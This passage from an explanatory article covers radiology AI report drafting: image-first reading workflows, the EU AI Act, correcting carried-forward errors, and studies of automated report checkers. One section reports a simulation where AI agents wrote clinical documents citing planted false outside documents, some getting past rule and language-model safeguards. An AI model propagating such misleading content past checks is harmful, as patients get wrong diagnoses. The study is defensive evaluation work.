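The following workflow and the one for cancer follow-up are proposals that combine these practices. The first is for a patient who arrives at the emergency department short of breath, when the radiologist has only minutes and most needs to know what is wrong now.

1. If software suspects an emergency, it moves the radiograph up the list without showing what it suspects. The patient gets a faster reading, and the radiologist still has to search the whole image.
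2. The radiologist opens the current image along with the symptoms and the reason for the examination. These are worth the risk of bias because they indicate which dangers to rule out. The prior report and the draft stay closed.
3. The radiologist records the most important urgent finding and its location, or that there is none. If the finding is life-threatening, the radiologist calls the treating doctor at once, since none of the later steps is worth a delay in treatment.
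4. The latest earlier radiograph opens without its report. It shows whether a tube has moved or a shadow is new. Older radiographs open only on request, because slow growth is rarely the urgent question.
5. The draft opens, with any disagreement about an urgent finding at the top. The model has received only the current image and the reason for the examination, so it can't copy "no pneumothorax" from yesterday's report. The software should block statements about change in this draft, because the model would have to invent them.
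6. The prior report opens last, and the radiologist adds the comparison and signs. If the old report has changed the radiologist's mind about an urgent finding, a colleague looks at the images too, if one is available.

Routine double reading is unsuitable here, because waiting for a second radiologist could harm the patient more than the occasional error a second reading would prevent.

### A workflow for cancer follow-up CT

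A follow-up CT after cancer treatment can usually wait for a more thorough reading. Interval change is the main question, and an error may affect treatment for years.

1. Software retrieves the images from the latest CT and the baseline CT, plus the CT on which the tumors were smallest if treatment has shrunk them. This protects against both slow growth and regrowth that the baseline alone would hide.
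2. The radiologist reads the current CT knowing the type of cancer and the treatment, but without the list of known lesions. The type of cancer suggests where to look for spread, whereas a list might lead the radiologist to stop searching once every item on it is accounted for. The radiologist then records the main findings.
3. The radiologist compares the current images with the older ones and measures the important lesions again on each scan. This keeps an old measurement error out of the new comparison.
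4. Meanwhile, the model describes the current CT and then compares it with the same older images. The software locks both texts before any program opens the prior report, so that the old wording can't influence them.
5. The software lists disagreements between the radiologist's notes, the model's texts and the prior report, starting with those that could affect treatment. The radiologist settles each one by looking at the images. The list has to be short, or radiologists will start to click through it. The full draft then opens with a source label on each sentence.
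6. If the prior report or the draft has changed a conclusion that affects treatment, a second radiologist reads the CT with the old images but without any of the reports or the first reader's opinion. If they disagree, a third decides. Limiting double reading to these cases keeps the cost down: if one CT in ten qualifies, a department that reads 20 a day needs about two extra readings, plus an occasional third opinion.
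7. The signed report gives the dates of all the scans used for comparison, so that the next radiologist knows what "unchanged" refers to.

In both workflows, the hospital should save the first impression with the draft and the signed report. Before adopting either workflow permanently, it could randomly assign examinations to the new order or the usual one and compare reading times and confirmed errors. Reviewers can then check signed reports for remaining errors.

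### What the EU AI Act requires

European law addresses automation bias directly, though it doesn't prescribe an order of reading. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI-enabled medical devices, such as diagnostic imaging software, fall into this class because an outside body must assess them before sale.

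The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current rule on human oversight. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, interpret that output correctly, and disregard or override it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so it is unclear whether a warning and some training would be enough for drafting software.

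*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism applies well to radiology, because a radiologist who understands automation bias may still work with software that opens the AI draft before the images.

The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, sets a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in such products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Systems already on the market or in use before then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether that deadline covers a particular public hospital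 may depend on the hospital's legal status.

A Commission proposal from December 2025 would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing. A hospital that buys drafting software before August 2028 therefore can't rely on the Act for these safeguards. It should write them into the contract, including the ability to hide the draft, withhold the prior report from the model and save the radiologist's first impression.

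## Finding and correcting errors in signed reports

Reading in a careful order will not catch every error before the report is signed. A missed error stays in the patient's record until someone finds it. Even then, the correction helps at the next scan only if it appears in the text that the next radiologist and the drafting model read.

### How departments learn of errors

Radiologists rarely hear about their own mistakes, because the patient usually goes back to a different doctor. In peer learning, radiologists submit errors and good catches from everyday work, and the group discusses them without scoring or blaming anyone. Discrepancy meetings, such as the forum that Nanapragasam and colleagues studied, also review disputed cases. Both depend on someone noticing the error. The next radiologist is best placed to notice a carried-forward error, but has often read the same wrong report.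 A radiologist who does notice may write the new report correctly without submitting the error for review. Departments should therefore ask for every case in which a radiologist contradicts a prior report, even if nobody was harmed.

Comparing reports with pathology results relies less on a radiologist suspecting an error. A program matches imaging reports with later biopsy and surgery results and lists the disagreements. But this covers only patients who had tissue removed. It may catch a false alarm within weeks, but it misses a tumor that the reports call a scar, because nobody biopsies it. When such a tumor is finally found, the department should reread all the earlier scans to find out how many reports repeated the mistake. Reviewers who know the outcome will spot the tumor more easily than the original readers could, so the department should mix in scans of healthy patients.

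Departments can also find errors by searching for corrections to old reports. For *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm*, researchers needed cases to test software that detects missed findings. They searched databases of 13 million radiology reports and found 3,469 chest radiograph reports with addenda from January 2015 to March 2021. A department could search its own archive the same way and check whether later reports included each correction or repeated the original error. Some addenda will be irrelevant, because radiologists also use them to record things like phone calls.

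### Second readings of outside scans

When a patient changes hospitals, the outside report becomes a prior report at the new hospital. Rereading the outside scan at that point can keep an error from carrying forward. According to *Considerations for Exchanging and Sharing Medical Images*, some organizations reread every outside examination and some reread none. Others reread only emergency scans, or up to two scans per patient that the clinicians choose.

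Kostrubiak, DeHay and colleagues (2020), in *Body MRI Subspecialty Reinterpretations at a Tertiary Care Center*, compared outside reports on MRI of the abdomen and pelvis with second readings by specialists at a referral hospital. After excluding 38 of 395 second readings from 2015 to 2018, for reasons such as a missing outside report, they found at least one discrepancy in 246 of the remaining 357 cases (68.9%, 95% confidence interval 63.8% to 73.7%). The most common cause was faulty reasoning, which accounted for 34.3% of the discrepancies. Imaging Technology News (2020) shows one such case, a 56-year-old woman whose outside report described an uncertain liver mass and recommended a biopsy. The images showed the classic features of a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels.

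The 68.9% covers only scans that doctors chose to have reread, so it is not the error rate of all outside reports. *Discrepancies between primary and secondary interpretations of pediatric nuclear medicine imaging examinations* lists the reasons for requesting a second reading as disagreement with the first reading, questions it left open, and greater confidence in the hospital's own radiologists. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 outside reports contain an error. Doctors request second readings for 60 of those 100, because something about the patient doesn't fit, and for 30 of the 900 correct ones. Two-thirds of the 90 reread reports then contain an error, although the rate across all 1,000 is 10%.

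The figure also depends on what counts as a discrepancy. Kostrubiak and colleagues counted any difference between the readings. *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* cites a study of 7,465 brain, head and spine examinations that counted only clinically important differences and found them in 7.7%. That study also compared the second readings with the definitive diagnosis and found that they were more accurate than the first in 84% of cases. In *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management*, pathology confirmed the second opinion in 93% of the head and neck cancer patients who had surgery. So specialists are usually right when they disagree with an outside report, but a hospital shouldn't count every disagreement as an error in the first reading.

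A specialist who reads the outside report first may repeat its mistake, so the hospital should apply image-first reading here too. It should also make sure the drafting model later receives the second report as well as the outside one.

### From the addendum to the next draft

In the invented example of the woman with yearly CTs after bowel cancer, three reports in a row left out a growing lung nodule before the radiologist caught it on the fourth scan. Even if the fourth report is correct, the three wrong ones stay in the record. A complete correction has four steps.

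1. The radiologist reopens the earlier images, confirms the nodule on each scan and measures it. This shows that the nodule grew over three years and is not new.
2. The radiologist adds an addendum to each of the three wrong reports. It should identify the wrong statement ("lungs clear") and give the correct one ("5 mm nodule in the left lung"). An addendum that mentions only the nodule leaves the reader to work out which sentence is wrong.
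3. If the correction could affect treatment, the radiologist calls the treating doctor, and they agree on who will tell the patient. An addendum alone isn't enough, because a doctor who has already read the report has no reason to open it again.
4. Someone checks the exact text that the drafting model would receive if the patient had another scan today. The corrected statement should be there, and the original should be gone or clearly marked as wrong.

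Even quick corrections can come after the patient has left. *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees* followed 28 wrong provisional readings that emergency staff logged over six months. The median time to the revised diagnosis was 4.8 hours, and 19 of the 28 patients had left the department by the time the emergency doctor heard about the revision. Doctors could reach all 19 by telephone, but a patient whose report was wrong years ago may have moved or changed doctors.

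The fourth step is easy to overlook because an addendum doesn't change the report it corrects. *Imaging Reports using HL7 Clinical Document Architecture* (2024), from DICOM, the standard for storing and exchanging medical images, specifies that the original stays unaltered and that people must read the two documents together. It also notes that some institutions forbid addenda and require a revised report that restates everything. A revised report is safer for a model, provided the software stops supplying the old version.

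Some databases store an addendum as a separate document. In the hospital data behind MIMIC's *radiology detail* table, each addendum is a note of its own, and only two identifiers link it to its parent report. Software that doesn't follow the link can go wrong in several ways:

- It retrieves only the original, so the model drafts "lungs remain clear" from a report that the radiologist has already corrected.
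- It retrieves only the addendum because that is the most recent document, and the model loses the rest of the report.
- It retrieves both without marking which one corrects the other, and the model has to choose between "lungs clear" and "5 mm nodule".

While Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) were developing the error checker described in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, the model often misread addenda and other leftover text and raised false alarms. They added a step in which a smaller model merged each addendum into the body of the report. A drafting system could do the same, but the merging program can also make mistakes, so the radiologist should approve the merged text when signing the addendum. The hospital can test the whole process with an invented patient whose report has an addendum, and repeat the test after every software update.

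### Checkers that read only text

Automatic checkers look for errors in a report before or after it is signed. The easiest ones to install analyze only the report's text, not the scan. They can flag a contradiction if, for example, the findings describe a mass in the left kidney but the impression places it in the right.

The best recent results come from *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the language model Qwen3 on 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, China. Two senior radiologists could identify an error from the text in 4.6% of the reports. The model flagged 99% of these, and 90% of its alerts were correct. On 300 reports known to contain errors, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists.

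Kim and colleagues had many more false alarms on 1,000 real American reports. Their best version raised 88 alerts, of which 14 were correct (16%). A simpler version raised 192 alerts and found about the same number of errors. Errors were rarer in the American reports, but that explains only part of the difference between the two studies, because Wang and colleagues' model also raised only about five false alarms per 1,000 reports, compared with 74 for Kim and colleagues' best version. A newer model and a definition of error that included typing mistakes and wrong numbering may account for much of the rest. Kim and colleagues reviewed only the flagged reports, so nobody knows how many errors their checker missed.

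Automated checkers do worse when finding an error requires medical knowledge. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted 1,024 errors in reports. GPT-4.1 found 66.5% of them, and the open model Llama 3.3 found 54.0%. GPT-4.1 detected 82% of wrong locations in CT reports but only 49% in MRI reports. It also detected between 34% and 48% of physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

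Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, trained a model specifically to detect report errors, and it reached an F1 of 0.780. They then used this model and GPT-4 to check 55,339 real chest X-ray reports. Both models found the same type of error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99, and at least one did in 163, so they often disagreed about what counts as an error. The trained model scored 0.750 on what the paper calls interval change errors, but these were contradictions within a single report, such as lung volumes that decrease in the findings and increase in the impression. Detecting such contradictions doesn't establish whether a tumor actually grew between two scans.

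Text checkers can still be useful. *RadCLARE* describes one for Chinese reports. In a test on 1,000 reports, it found 437 of the 506 errors, and 88% of its alerts were correct.

None of these results covers an error repeated throughout the record. Wang and colleagues excluded findings that are visible in the images but never mentioned in the report, so their 99% does not include missed nodules. Giving the checker all the earlier reports helps if they disagree, for example if five place a lesion on the left and one on the right. But if all six describe a tumor as a stable scar, there is no contradiction to find. The checker may then flag a seventh report, in which a radiologist correctly identifies the tumor, because it is the only one that differs. Radiologists should respond to such an alert by opening the images, and should never change the new report to match the old ones because of the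 alert alone.

### Giving the checker evidence from the image

A checker needs evidence from outside the reports to find an error that every report repeats. Cheng, Wen and Lu built a checker called RAD-LINTER that gets this evidence from the radiograph (*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, November 2026). An image classifier scores the radiograph for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart, and a small language model then compares the scores with the report. For example, RAD-LINTER raises an alert if the score for fluid around the lung is high but the report reads "no effusion".

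The researchers tested RAD-LINTER, which uses a language model, on 524 pairs of reports and scores. They paired each report once with scores that fitted it and once with scores that didn't, so a checker that ignored either input could be right only half the time. RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, and a simpler keyword program judged 80.5% correctly. RAD-LINTER's advantage came from understanding how reports express findings, including uncertain ones. When the score was high and the report denied or didn't mention the finding, the situation most like a missed nodule, the keyword program did just as well (98.2% against 97.4%).

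These figures measure agreement with the classifier's scores, which can be wrong. The researchers also took the scores from other patients' images, so the test included no confirmed errors in real reports. A tumor that several radiologists missed is probably hard for a classifier to detect too, and a classifier limited to nine diseases would have had no score for the inhaled dental crown. Cheng and colleagues plan to test the checker next on images paired with their own reports and have radiologists judge the alerts.

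General-purpose models can examine the images directly. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could correct ten chest X-ray drafts with planted errors, using the images and any prior studies. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each produced six reports without a significant error, Claude Opus 5.5 produced five and Claude Opus 5 three. With ten cases and one attempt each, these differences mean little, but none of the models was reliable. The paper lists leaving an error in the draft because of a conflict with a prior study as a known failure. The models were not allowed to add findings, so the test didn't cover findings missing entirely from the draft.

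### Rules and language models against plausible mistakes

Hospitals can also check software-written text before it enters the record. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of safeguard in a simulation. Six AI agents (models that use software tools to complete a task) used invented patient records to write documents such as summaries for cancer conferences. In about half of the cases, one outside document contained a plausible false statement. For example, a transfer letter might name the wrong side.

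| Safeguard | Attempts with at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Fixed rules added | 16.7% |
| Fixed rules and a language-model checker added | 13.2% |

The rules checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was the current version. Alone, they reduced serious errors by 2.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a drop of 6.1 to a rise of 0.5). Adding the language model reduced serious errors by a further 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The study didn't test the language model without the rules, so it can't show which works better alone.

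When an outside document was misleading, 17.4% of attempts still ended in a serious error with both safeguards in place. The agents had usually opened the false document, and 58% of their seriously wrong statements in these cases cited it as the source. A wrong prior report would probably also get past these safeguards, since it is a real, current document about the right patient. Using a larger model as the checker did not help in a small follow-up test. Two-thirds of the actions that the safeguards blocked were correct, which would take up staff time in a hospital. The rule about current versions is still worth copying, because it can stop a drafting model from using a report without its addendum.

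### Four measures and how they can mislead

A department that uses AI drafts needs figures it can track monthly. Four are practical if it keeps the drafts, signed reports and addenda.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Carry-over rate | Sentences in the signed report that match the prior report, divided by all sentences |
| Disproved share | Carried statements that later evidence contradicts, divided by all carried statements |
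| Edit rate | Drafts that the radiologist changed before signing, divided by all drafts |
| Time to correction | Time from the first wrong signature until the corrected text reaches the model |

A high carry-over rate may be harmless, because the same sentence can correctly describe a healthy liver every year. The rate may also be low despite copying if the model rewrites "stable scar" as "unchanged scarring". Counting statements with the same meaning is more informative than counting identical sentences, but takes more work.

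The share of carried-over statements later disproved comes closer to measuring harm, but it depends on how often the statements are tested. Suppose 2,000 statements carry over, later scans or biopsies test 100 of them, and five turn out to be wrong. Five out of 2,000 is 0.25%, but that figure treats every untested statement as correct. Five out of the 100 tested is 5%, which is probably too high for the whole group because doctors tend to test the doubtful ones. A department should report both figures, because otherwise it could appear to improve just by ordering fewer tests.

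A low edit rate can mean that the drafts are good or that radiologists are not reading them carefully, and a high rate can reflect style changes. Vosshenrich and colleagues found that "one" and "none" were among the four most frequently changed words in trainees' reports, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* shows how much the rate can vary between people. Reviewers corrected 4% of one radiologist's night reports and 61% of another's daytime reports. At night, they also corrected a larger share of reports by radiologists with over ten years' experience (36%) than by those with three (15%). Skill alone is unlikely to explain this difference, which may be due to the cases or the reviewers.

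Time to correction can be measured only for errors that someone has found. In *Clinical importance of second-opinion interpretations by radiologists specializing in gynecologic oncology*, the median time between conflicting first and second reports was five weeks, compared with 4.8 hours in the emergency department. The cancer center was rereading scans from other hospitals, while the emergency department was checking its own trainees' work, so the longer time doesn't mean the cancer center was less careful. When a department starts looking for old errors, its median will rise as it finds them, so it should also publish how many errors it found and how old the oldest was.

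### What 300 clean reports can show

The most direct check is to audit a random sample of follow-up reports. Suppose a department audits 300 and finds no carried-forward errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a clean audit is 4.9%, which is unusual but possible. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives p = 0.99%, the highest rate still compatible with the audit at 95% confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of reports audited. At that rate, a department that signs 20,000 follow-up reports a year could still have up to about 200 with a carried-forward error.

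An audit of 300 reports can miss a real problem. If 2% of prior reports contain a serious error and 40% of those errors survive the next visit, as in the starting values of the survival model, 0.8% of follow-up reports will repeat one. The audit would find no repeated errors about 9% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the department would need about 3,000 reports with no repeated errors.

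The calculation also assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the upper limit rises from 1.0% to about 1.7%. To catch more, they should judge the images before reading any text. Departments can find more errors by auditing suspicious cases, such as reports that contradict the AI draft, but they should keep these targeted audits separate from the random sample used to estimate the error rate.
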